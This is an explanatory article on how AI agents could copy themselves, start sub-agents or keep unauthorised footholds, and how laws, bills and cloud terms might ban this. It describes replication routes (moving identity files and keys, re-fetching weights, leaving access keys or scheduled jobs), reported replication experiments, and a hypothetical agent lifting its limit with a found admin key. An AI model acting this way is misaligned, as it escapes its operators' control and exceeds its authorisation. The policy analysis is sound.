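# Banning AI agents from copying themselves or running where they are not authorised

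## What counts as self-replication, spawning and unauthorised presence

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or an API (the interface through which one program calls another). Companies use agents to write software, run tests and manage servers, and much of that work involves starting new programs on rented machines. Some lawmakers and researchers want to forbid agents from copying themselves, starting further agents, or keeping access to computers, accounts and services that nobody authorised them to use.

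These prohibitions cover different conduct. An agent can start fifty helpers without copying itself, and it can remain on a server where it is not authorised without starting anything there. Sources also define replication differently, so the same event can count as replication under one definition but not another. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, self-replication means that an agent puts a complete working replica of itself, including the model, on other machines without human supervision. *Agency (Self-Proliferation)*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's online catalogue of AI risks, includes copying within a single data centre as well as across networks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for agents, uses "AI agent" for anything that another agent has created,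 whether or not it is a copy.

### The parts of an agent

Considering an agent's parts separately removes much of the confusion, because a copy can work without having all of them in the new place.

The largest part is the model's weights, the file of learned numbers, or parameters, that makes up the model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, and the largest models that anyone may download are around that size. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, at over a terabyte. For running Kimi K3, another large downloadable model, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors or eight of AMD's MI355X. Smaller models need far less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously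 Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA A100.

The scaffold is the code, prompts, memory files and tool connections that turn a model into an agent. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became very popular in early 2026, a few plain text files contain everything that distinguishes one agent from another. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the framework inserts two of these files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, into the prompt at every turn. AGENTS.md contains an instruction to read SOUL.md (the agent's character), MEMORY.md and the daily logs. The framework also sends the agent a new prompt about every thirty minutes, so the agent can act without a message from anyone.

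Memory is part of the scaffold, but unlike the rest of it, memory grows. A copy without the memory files would still run, but it would have no history and no list of unfinished tasks. Two copies that start with the same memory start to differ as soon as each adds to its own.

Credentials are the passwords, API keys and card numbers that give the agent access to systems and services. They take up a few lines of text, and the other parts are mostly useless without them.

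That leaves compute, which involves two machines. One runs the scaffold and can be the cheapest server available. The other runs the model and needs expensive processors. An agent that calls a hosted model, one that an AI company runs on its own hardware, only has to find the first machine. Its identity files and a working key must move there, but anyone can download the framework, and the weights stay where they are. For the agent to be independent of the AI company, the new location must also have the weights and hardware that can run them.

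### Starting sub-agents inside an account

Suppose a firm gives an agent an account with a cloud provider and asks it to test a program. The agent divides the job and starts a helper for each piece. For each helper, the scaffold just opens another conversation with the same model, with a different prompt but the same key, often on the same machine.

An ordinary engineering reason to do this is that a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a helper starts with an empty window. Air and colleagues split their agent in two so that the search for a way into a machine would not use up the space needed for the installation.

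An agent that starts a helper for a single task is spawning. The helper usually has a narrower prompt than its parent and stops when the task is done, so it isn't really a copy of the parent. A good test for replication is whether a second instance with the same instructions and memory would carry on the whole job if somebody shut down the original. An agent can replicate in this way without anything leaving the account. Cloud engineers set up duplicates like this on purpose, to keep a service running when one machine fails.

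Spawning can do damage without crossing a boundary. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists excessive use of resources, and disregard of resource quotas, among the dangers of agents that replicate. A large group of helper agents could use just as many resources even if none were copies.

### Copying the scaffold and calling a hosted model

The fullest account of copying without weights is *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay that the user eggsyntax posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026. Eggsyntax later acknowledged that the idea had precursors. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, already included an "API only" version.

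The argument starts from how much smaller an agent's defining files are than a model's weights. The files that define a particular OpenClaw agent total about 50 KB. Even with a history and a to-do list added, eggsyntax expects the total to stay below a millionth of the size of a weights file. A slow home connection can upload that much in about a second, but would take more than nine days to upload a terabyte.

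The essay gives a harmless example. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent, names it BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a virtual server and connects to it. It then downloads the public OpenClaw code, copies over SOUL.md and its other personality files, and starts the new instance. Two agents are now running with the same character and much the same aims. Usually, both would send text to an AI company's API and act on the response, so neither would hold a model itself.

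The copy still needs somewhere to run and, sooner or later, money. Some hosts have free tiers, and some users leave a card number or a logged-in payment account within the agent's reach. eggsyntax also points to experiments in which agents try to earn money through gig work, prediction markets and new crypto tokens, but concedes that many fail. Readers disagreed about how tight the budget would be. One reckoned that one unit of the cryptocurrency ether buys around 500 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. A parent agent could divide that among a hundred copies and each would still have 5 million, far more than fits in a context window. Another reader, who was running an OpenClaw agent, thought that only the expensive frontier models made such an agent effective, and doubted that shady crypto income could pay for many of them.

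One commenter preferred the term "scaffolded system" to "personality". In reply, eggsyntax explained that "personality" was meant to make a point people kept missing, which is that only the handful of identity files has to move. The model doesn't need to, nor does most of the scaffold, which is in a public repository.

It is unclear whether an agent transferred to a different model is still the same agent. *Persona self replication experiment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o further to support a particular persona, then having the persona direct its own transfer to an unmodified GPT-4o and later to Llama-3.3-70B, a quite different model. The paper reports that the original had trouble telling the offspring from itself. A model's judgement of its own likeness is weak evidence, but the experiment makes it harder to define a copy by its weights.

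The essay describes four ways to stop such agents and the limits of each. A hosting company can shut down the server, if someone finds it and a company is in charge of it. The AI company behind the API can refuse the agent's calls, but the agent may switch to another provider or, as open models improve, run without one. Banks can block cards, but crypto tokens are harder to deal with. Researchers can look for security holes in the framework itself, but this works only until its maintainers fix them.

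The bad case is a host that nobody is in charge of. Moltbunker, the project that prompted the essay, advertises a decentralised network on which agents could deploy and replicate themselves without gatekeepers. Eggsyntax thinks it is probably a scam but finds it plausible that a working equivalent will appear within a year. Even so, Eggsyntax compares the threat to computer viruses, which cost everyone money and cause trouble, rather than to the seizure of power that some people fear if models escape with their weights.

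A commenter objected that this made replication sound too easy, because the web has many defences against bots. Almost every agent the commenter had used failed reCAPTCHA v2, a common test for telling people from programs, unless it had outside help. Registering with cloud services and obtaining API keys are further obstacles. The commenter argued that agents would not overcome all of these overnight, so defenders could study failed attempts first, and that any agents that did get through would probably depend on one route that somebody could then close.

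This is a decent objection to one step, opening new accounts. It doesn't apply to BobClaw, which used a login Alice already had, or to cases where a person solves the puzzle for the agent, whether paid or just curious. It also rests on one user's experience with the models of early 2026. Eggsyntax replied that the essay had already dealt with most of these points, and added only that if the agent now acts outside human control, it matters little whether a human meant it to spread or an ordinary prompt caused that by accident. The objection seems to show only that bot checks make new accounts hard to open, which leaves credentials people have already handed over as the easier route.

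### Copying the weights and running them elsewhere

An agent that copies its weights has to do more work. It needs access to a machine with enough memory and suitable processors. It must copy the weights file, scaffold and prompt onto that machine, install an inference server (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), and check that the new model responds. Air and colleagues count a replication as successful once the replica answers requests. They use a separate, stricter test for whether the replica can launch an agent against the next machine.

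Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from Anthropic, note that a replicator could download its weights again from a public hub instead of copying them from the old machine to the new one. Some agents in the experiments of Air and colleagues did this unprompted, fetching the file from Hugging Face, a public library of models. To anyone watching the network, that part of the process would look like a developer downloading a model.

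An agent built on Claude or GPT can't copy its own weights this way, because they sit on the company's servers and the API returns only the model's output. When Air and colleagues tested such models, they had the models install the weights of Qwen, an open model, instead. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and set up the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each target. Tom's Hardware objected that GLM-5.2 was therefore not replicating itself, and the objection looks right. An agent that installs a different model on another machine has spawned and has propagated (spread from one machine, account or service to another). One could call this self-replication only if one identified the agent with its scaffold and aims, and those moved across too.

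Copying the weights matters because it makes the copies harder to stop. An AI company can stop a copy that calls its API by refusing the calls, but stopping copies that have their own weights requires finding and disabling every machine that runs one. If each copy makes the next without a user's help, the agent has become a worm, the term security engineers have long used for ordinary programs that spread this way.

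### Leaving something behind

An agent can also leave a system without copying itself but keep a way to get back in. The simplest way is an account at some service that the agent can log in to again later. On a server, the agent can leave an access key, which is one line of text in a settings file and usually keeps working after the administrator changes the password.

A scheduled job is a command that the operating system runs at set times, such as three every morning. OpenClaw has its own scheduled prompts, which serve legitimate purposes. A deployed function is a small program that a cloud provider stores and runs whenever a request arrives at a certain address. Nothing runs between requests, so an administrator checking the list of active machines won't see it.

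None of these four things requires a model to be present on the system. A key or a job can stay in place for months while the agent that left it is switched off, and any later agent that finds a note of it in a memory file can use it. Administrators leave the same things on systems every working day. An unauthorised presence differs from routine maintenance in whether anybody allowed it, not in any technical feature.

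### Who has to give permission

Permission can come from the operator's instructions to the agent, the consent of the system's owner, or the terms that customers accept when they sign up for a service. These sources sometimes conflict.

An incident from July 2026 shows that a model can have an instruction from its operator without consent from the owners of the systems it acts on. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompt told its models they were in a simulated environment with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the environment did have internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

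An agent can also have a host's permission but lack its operator's. This happens if the operator tells it to stay where it is and it then opens an account with a web host that lets anyone sign up, because such a host has agreed in advance to take new customers. The host's terms matter too. In a hypothetical case where DigitalOcean's terms barred unattended software from renting servers, BobClaw's copy would have broken them, even though Alice had asked for the copy and the system had accepted her login.

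Terms are in a way the owner's consent with the conditions written down beforehand. Computer-misuse law has its own tests for whether breaking a condition cancels the consent. To describe what an agent did, it is enough to call infrastructure authorised when both its owner and the agent's operator have allowed the agent to use it, and to note separately any terms the agent broke.

A working credential does not settle whether an agent's presence is authorised. According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. A log entry that records a valid key is evidence that the key worked, but the agent may have found that key without being given it.

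### One agent, ten machines, six actions

Suppose a software firm runs a coding agent on a hosted model. The firm gives the agent a cloud account, tells it to use no more than ten machines, and lets it log in once to a customer's server to install the finished program. The agent starts on machine one and does the following overnight.

| Action | Spawning | Self-replication | Propagation | Unauthorised presence | Why |
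|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts a sub-agent on machine one to write tests | Yes | No | No | No | The helper has a narrower prompt and ends with its task. Nothing leaves the machine. |
| 2. Rents eight more machines and starts a test-runner on each | Yes | No | Yes | No | The agent's work has spread to other machines, all within the limit. |
| 3. Copies its identity files, memory and API key to machine ten and starts a second instance there | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The second instance would carry on if machine one failed. It is still inside the limit. |
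| 4. Finds an administrator's key, lifts the limit and starts a helper on machine eleven | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The cloud provider is willing to rent the machine, but the operator has ruled it out. |
| 5. Leaves its own access key on the customer's server after the installation | No | No | No | Yes | Nothing new is running. The customer agreed to one login, and the key allows more. |
| 6. Opens an account with a second cloud provider, using the firm's card | No | No | No | Yes | The account is empty, but it gives the agent a place to act that its operator never allowed. |

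Only the third action is self-replication in the plain sense, and it may well be the one that would bother the firm least, since plenty of engineers would want a spare instance. A strict reader could reply that permission to use ten machines does not include permission to make a second agent. If the firm had said so, making the spare would breach its instructions, even though the agent was otherwise free to use those machines.

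The eleventh machine is harder to judge than the table suggests, because the technical record would be the same whatever the reason for the limit of ten. Lifting the limit is serious if it was there to contain the agent, but an overspend if it was set to keep the bill down. Using an administrator's key the agent had found would worry most people either way.

The customer's server is a difficult case because so little has happened there. No copy exists and no program is running, so a ban on copying or starting agents wouldn't apply. If the agent had left a scheduled job instead of the key, each run of the job would start a process, and the entry under spawning would change to "yes".

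The new account is empty when the agent opens it. If the agent then uploaded its identity files and API key and started an instance there, every column would read "yes", and deleting the firm's ten-machine account would not stop the agent. The firm would also have to cancel the API key. If the copy had obtained its own key by then, the firm could do nothing directly and would have to ask the second cloud provider or the AI company to cut off the copy.

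## How proposed and existing rules word the restriction

A rule covering everything that agent did overnight would have to prohibit copying, spawning and unauthorised presence, and perhaps include a separate provision for systems designed to do these things. No statute in force appears to combine them. Parts of such a rule exist in scientists' declarations, bills in the US Congress, two laws on the risks of large models, and the contracts that customers of AI and cloud companies accept.

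### The texts and their status

Two declarations explicitly mention copying. The older one came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, set out five red lines that no AI system should cross. One rules out any system "able to" copy or improve itself unless a person has explicitly approved this and given "assistance". The line covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies.

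The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Like the earlier declaration, it is not binding. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not specify them. The organisers' suggestions include a ban on developing or deploying systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

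Many of the proposals in Congress came after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill did not yet have a number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

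Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is at an earlier stage. In late September, Khanna gave the broadcaster CNBC a summary of the bill he planned to introduce (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*), so its wording may still change. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

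One other federal bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, names self-replication, but as something to study. Rep. Sherman's office presents the bill as a response to the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, and the bill would fund research on monitoring for this. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act deal with shutting systems down and keeping track of them.

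Of the two laws already in force, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to naming the conduct. Recital 110 lists models "making copies of themselves" as a risk, but recitals only explain a European law and impose no duties. Article 55 requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents, but self-copying is not one of them.

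The contracts are the most widely used of these texts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) forbids customers from violating the security, integrity or availability of any network or computer. Google Cloud's policy bars customers from intentionally distributing viruses and worms, the closest any of these companies comes to naming propagation. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids gaining unauthorised access to systems and creating malware.

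| Text | Who must comply | What it forbids or requires | Whose permission counts | State of mind | Exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing statement | Nobody in law | No system able to copy or improve itself | Any human's, with assistance | None stated | None stated | None |
| Global Call, suggested line | States, if they agree to it | No developing or deploying of systems capable of replicating | Any human's | None stated | None stated | Left to the agreement |
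| Sanders–Casar bill | Any person or entity | No superintelligence or "precursor" systems; a pause on advanced AI | A new federal department's, for advanced AI; nobody's, for superintelligence | None stated in the sponsors' summary | Less advanced AI, from the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
| Khanna's planned bill | Frontier labs and their staff | No self-improving models; no disabling of safeguards | A new federal agency's | "Knowingly", for unauthorised deployment | None announced | Criminal, length not announced |
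| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce the risks | No permission needed | Intention or negligence, for fines | Military use; research before release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Act | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents | No permission needed | None for reporting | Lawful federal activity, among others | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
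| AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic terms | Customers | No attacks on other people's systems; no worms or malware | The system owner's | Intention, in Google's rule on worms | Work that the owner has authorised | Loss of the account |

### Acts, abilities and designs

The texts differ most in what triggers them. A conduct rule is broken only when the forbidden act takes place. A capability rule covers a system that is able to perform the act. A designed-to clause covers a system that was engineered to perform it, whether or not it has ever done so.

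A capability rule covers a coding agent that could copy itself but never has. A conduct rule doesn't, and a designed-to clause probably doesn't either, since the agent's makers built it to write software. Suppose instead that a student writes an agent that is meant to install itself on every machine it reaches, but a bug would stop it from working. The designed-to clause covers this agent, but the capability rule doesn't, because the agent can't spread. A conduct rule would apply only if the student tried to release it and the law also punished attempts.

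The contracts mostly restrict conduct, but Anthropic's policy also restricts some tools by their design. It bans unauthorised access, and separately forbids customers to create automated tools designed to compromise many systems for malicious purposes, or persistent-access tools designed to work beneath a system's normal security. A lawmaker might want roughly this combination of rules. However, the policy is a private contract about what people build with a model, and it does not mention agents that copy themselves.

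A New York licensing bill, which has not become law, has the broadest wording about what a system is designed to do. In the text on the New York State Senate's website, high-risk systems include those "designed to, whether directly or indirectly, on purpose or without purpose," cause listed harms, the first of which is material harm to persons. It is hard to see how a system could be designed to cause harm without purpose. The drafters may have wanted to cover harmful side effects, in which case "designed to" adds little.

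Both declarations are capability rules, and "able to" in the Beijing statement has two readings. If it means what a model can do where it is running, a developer can comply by keeping a model that knows how to copy itself on a machine from which nothing can leave. If it means skill, the statement rules out any model good enough to set up a server for a customer, since setting up a server for itself takes much the same work. The signatories were probably more concerned with preventing copying than with limiting the skill.

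The Sanders–Casar bill is also a capability rule, and its definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, first defined superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. In the 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition no longer mentions easy modification. It covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or have sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity.

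Those words would have mattered a good deal for agents, because a model without tools can't copy anything, but a user can add a scaffold in an afternoon. Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor could have held what the model might do with a scaffold against the developer of the bare model. Under the later definition, a prosecutor would presumably have to look at the system as it stands. Under both, an agent that spreads competently but does little else well would fall outside the first branch, and the second requires far more than a foothold on some servers.

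The bill also bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which could cover ordinary agents. Casar's examples, as listed by Roll Call, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In the release, Casar added the capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Self-replication isn't among these examples, and an agent can copy itself without modifying its own functions, but a statutory list could be longer. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has the banned traits.

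The treatment of shutdown also changed. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders listed "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities that would bring a system under the ban. An agent with working copies on several hosts might well qualify, since stopping one copy leaves the others running. The release of 23 September instead lists this ability, along with unauthorised cyberattacks, among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new department would supervise. This suggests that a developer could keep such a system once the ability was removed.

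Accounts of Khanna's planned bill do not make clear whether it would restrict what models do or what they are capable of doing. Stan's version seems to restrict conduct, because it applies to models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that alter their main goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a temporary ban on AI that is *capable* of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input. A lab whose model could rewrite its shutdown controls but never has would comply with the first version but breach the second. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference may disappear when Khanna publishes the text.

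### What would count as a copy

None of the declarations or public summaries defines copying precisely enough to settle whether an agent whose parts are on different machines has copied itself. BobClaw, the OpenClaw agent in the example above, moved its identity files to a new server while its model stayed with the AI company. The European recital refers to *models* that make copies of themselves, and BobClaw's model was not copied. The Beijing signatories wrote about an AI *system*, a broader term that could include the scaffold, in which case BobClaw did copy itself.

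The extension to new systems "of similar or greater abilities" has odd results when applied to spawning. A helper that runs on the same model as its parent arguably has similar abilities, even if its prompt is narrower and it stops after ten minutes. Read literally, the wording could therefore cover every sub-agent that starts without a person's explicit approval, including the harmless helpers that coding agents routinely start. In Anthropic's worm experiment, a large model installed a much smaller one on each target. The wording might not cover that spread, because the smaller model was neither an exact copy nor of similar ability.

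The European recital avoids part of this problem by mentioning both copies and models that train other models. Casar's phrase about AI that develops new AI has a similar scope. Both concern making new models, though, and installing a model that somebody else has already trained doesn't involve making one.

### Whose permission, and what a person must know

Under the previous section's definition, infrastructure is authorised only if both the machine's owner and the agent's operator have allowed the agent to use it. None of these texts requires both permissions.

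The declarations require human approval but do not specify whose. A thief who tells an agent to spread through a hospital's network has explicitly approved the copying, and if he supplies stolen passwords, he has also assisted it. It is very unlikely that the signatories in Beijing meant to permit this. They were concerned about systems that escape human control, and a separate red line of theirs deals with autonomous cyberattacks. Still, a legislature that copied the sentence into a statute would have to require the consent of whoever owns the computers, or the statute would not cover deliberate misuse.

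The word "assistance" makes the Beijing line stricter than the Global Call's suggestion. Alice authorised the copy when she told BobClaw to copy itself, and that is enough to meet the Global Call's suggestion. She then went to sleep, so whether she also assisted depends on whether leaving a login within the agent's reach counts as help. If it doesn't, BobClaw crossed the Beijing line even though it did what its owner wanted.

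Under the two American bills, the government grants authorisation. The Sanders and Casar bill would require firms to submit plans to the new department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. Superintelligence would be illegal even with approval. Khanna's agency would license both training and deployment, so an "unauthorised system" in that bill is presumably one without a licence. The word has a different meaning in computer security. On this reading of the bill, a licensed model would remain authorised even if it broke into a customer's server, while an unlicensed one would be unauthorised even if it never left its developer's machines.

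The cloud companies' rules depend on whether a system's owner consented, which protects third parties but does little for the operator. The coding agent that opened an account with a second cloud provider did so without its firm's permission, but it attacked nobody's system, so the rules on attacks and malware don't cover what it did. The provider might object on other grounds, such as a term that only an authorised representative may open an account.

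The state of mind a rule requires of a person matters because a developer may not expect a model to spread. A court can't examine an agent's intent as it would a defendant's, so it has to consider what the people who built or ran the agent intended or knew. In CNBC's account of Khanna's bill, quoted by Common Dreams, the criminal penalties would fall on developers who turn off safeguards, logging, containment or kill switches, and on those who "knowingly deploy an unauthorized system". In that wording, "knowingly" applies only to deployment. An engineer who turned off logging to fix a fault, without thinking of it as a safeguard, might have committed the offence, depending on how the final text is punctuated and what else it contains.

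Sanders and Casar's summary does not specify a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, for breaking the bans. Their penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and in American criminal law an attempt normally requires intent. A completed violation could be unintentional, because a developer might discover only after training that a model has a banned characteristic. When Congress leaves a knowledge requirement out of a serious crime, American courts usually read one in, and a sentence of up to twenty years would give them reason to do so here. Stating the requirement in the law would be safer. The European Act does so for its fines, which the Commission can impose only for intentional or negligent breaches.

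### Reaching copies through loss of control

Several of these texts could apply to a spreading agent without mentioning copies, because they target the consequences people fear from copying. As Stan describes it, Khanna's agency would set controls to stop models from escaping labs and roaming the internet, along with standards for sandboxes (closed test environments), air gaps and kill switches. These controls would plainly cover a model that moved its own weights out of a lab, but a rule about labs would miss a small agent that started on a customer's laptop.

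In the text of the California Act that Counsel Stack publishes, two kinds of critical safety incident are the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights and the loss of control of a frontier model, each defined as resulting in death or bodily injury. If a model copied its weights to a rented server and earned money from gig work without killing or injuring anyone, neither entry would require a report, even if the developer was very worried.

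A separate entry, which does not require an injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An escape that involved faked logs could fall under it. But the entry excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it would not cover an agent that openly copied itself using access somebody had left unsecured, because that involves no deception.

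The same text excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This matters for agents because they always combine a model with other software. The exclusion probably wouldn't help a developer if the decision to spread and the method came from the model, but it might if a fixed script in the scaffold did the copying and the model only wrote the emails. The Act also covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The 27-billion-parameter open model that replicated in Air and colleagues' experiments is very unlikely to meet that threshold.

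Unlike a rule that names copying, a loss-of-control rule doesn't have to define what counts as a copy, so it avoids the identity problems with BobClaw and the small installed model. The drawback, at least in California's version, is that the law applies only at a late stage.

### The older meaning of "presence"

Computer security had a concept of unwanted presence long before lawmakers worried about AI agents. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often a state's intelligence service, that gets into an organisation's systems and stays. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined the term. Under its definition, such an attacker typically aims "to establish and extend its presence within the information technology infrastructure of organizations" in order to extract information, undermine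 an important part of the organisation's work, or put itself in a position to do so later.

The definition closely follows one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which refers to "footholds" and adds that the attacker pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defenders' efforts. Establishing and extending a presence are acts that don't require a copy. An attacker with one stolen password has established a presence, and using that password to get two more extends the presence. The words about the future also fit the access key that the coding agent left on the customer's server, since the key put the agent in a position to return.

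SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access, including by advanced persistent threats. The bill treated the attacker as someone trying to reach the model, not as the model itself, and it did not make presence in a system an offence. Using its description of these attackers in a rule about agents would therefore turn the description into a test of guilt, and some of the wording is poorly suited to that. "Typically" can describe how attackers usually behave, but a prosecutor has to prove what a particular defendant did. "Significant resources" would exclude a low-cost agent running on a free server.

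"Adversary" is harder to replace, because in the security definition it distinguishes an intruder from a customer. Every firm that rents a server has a presence in its cloud provider's infrastructure and extends it by renting another. A ban on agents that establish or extend a presence on services or APIs would cover an agent that did the same, unless the ban also required the presence to be unauthorised. Its drafters would then have to specify whose authorisation counts.

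## Rules that reach systems "designed to" spread

Drafters have to decide when the offence begins, as well as whose permission counts. Suppose the student whose self-installing agent has a bug has finished the program but not yet run it. A rule against *making* an agent designed to spread would already apply, even though nothing has spread.

### Liability before any copy exists

A "designed to" clause only describes a kind of system. How early liability starts depends on what the rule bans people from doing with that system, such as making, possessing, supplying or releasing it.

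California's computer-crime statute, *Section 502* of the Penal Code (2024), defines a "computer contaminant" as any set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information in a computer without the permission of the information's owner. The definition expressly includes viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating" and designed to do such things as consume computer resources. The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2009) already contained this wording. But the offence is knowingly *introducing* a contaminant into a computer or network, so the student who has only saved the file has probably not committed it. One could argue that typing a program already introduces it into a computer, but then the word "introduces" would hardly narrow the offence.

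If the student gave the program to a friend to use, another paragraph might apply, which bans knowingly providing a means of illegal access without permission. A first violation of that paragraph that causes no injury carries a fine of up to $1,000. The lightest penalty range for introducing a contaminant is up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

The definition fits AI agents less well than it fits worms. An OpenClaw agent's character and aims are English text for a model to read, and the model's weights are numbers, so a defendant could argue that neither is a set of "computer instructions". Elsewhere the section defines a program as instructions "and related data", but the contaminant definition doesn't mention data. A court might well reject the argument, since the computer ultimately acts on both the text and the weights. The definition also depends on the permission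 of whoever owns the *information*. An agent built to copy its operator's files to a host the operator had ruled out might therefore count as a contaminant, even if the host was willing to accept it as a customer.

The law of attempt already covers people who have not finished their crimes. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and American courts commonly require a "substantial step". Either way, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant meant to commit a particular offence and had made some progress towards it. If the student releases the agent on Monday and the bug stops it, that is very likely an attempt at unauthorised access. An English court would probably treat what the student had done by Friday night as only preparation. An American court might go further, because the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, allows possession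 of materials specially designed for a crime to count as a substantial step. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the student planned to commit the crime.

A rule against systems "designed to" spread can apply to someone who has no plan to release one. Somebody who writes spreading agents for sale may have no victim in mind and may not care whether the buyer ever runs them. The law of attempt doesn't fit this person, who usually isn't liable as an accomplice until the buyer does something. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) justifies tool offences by arguing that criminals' demand for tools may create a black market, so the law should prohibit dangerous acts "at the source", before anyone breaks into anything. It cites a 1929 treaty on counterfeit money as an earlier example.

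According to slides published by the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), an association of hackers, German law did not punish attempts to spy on or intercept data, but it did punish preparing to do so with a suitable program. Someone who tried and failed to break into a computer could not be punished for the attempt, but might already have committed an offence by writing the program.

### How lawmakers keep ordinary tools out

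Any offence of this kind has to account for software that both attackers and administrators use. The usual example is nmap, a free program that lists the machines on a network and the services they offer. Attackers run it before breaking in, and administrators run it to see what an attacker would find.

Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its parties to punish the production, sale, distribution and possession of certain devices, including programs. The device must be "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose" of committing one of the convention's main offences. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters debated the word "primarily" at length. They thought that limiting the article to devices designed exclusively for crime would make the offence almost impossible to prove, while including all devices would leave the defendant's intent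 as the only difference between a crime and lawful trade. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools, meaning those with both lawful and criminal uses. The article also requires that the defendant directly intend somebody to use the device for an offence, and it excludes tools made for authorised testing.

A state can opt out of most of Article 6, though it must still punish the sale or distribution of passwords. The United Nations' newer cybercrime convention also includes an offence that the SIRIUS Project, a European programme on electronic evidence, lists as "misuse of devices".

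Article 6 depends on the convention's other offences: illegal access, illegal interception, and interference with data or systems. Self-copying is not one of them. An agent designed to guess passwords and move into the machines they protect is designed to commit illegal access, but one designed to earn money, rent servers and install itself on them may not be designed to commit any of these offences. To cover the second agent, a legislature would have to make its spread unlawful before it could punish people for building agents to do it.

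Germany's version, section 202c of its Criminal Code, left out the word "primarily". As enacted in 2007, it set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or passing on computer programs "whose purpose" is such an offence. Stuckenberg had warned in *Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, that harmless everyday programs can also be used for these crimes, so being suitable for them must not be enough for a program to be covered. Schuster (2008) found conflicting hints in the legislative record about what "purpose" meant. The government thought it was enough for crime to be *one* of a tool's objective purposes, while parliament's legal committee wanted to cover only tools made chiefly for crime.

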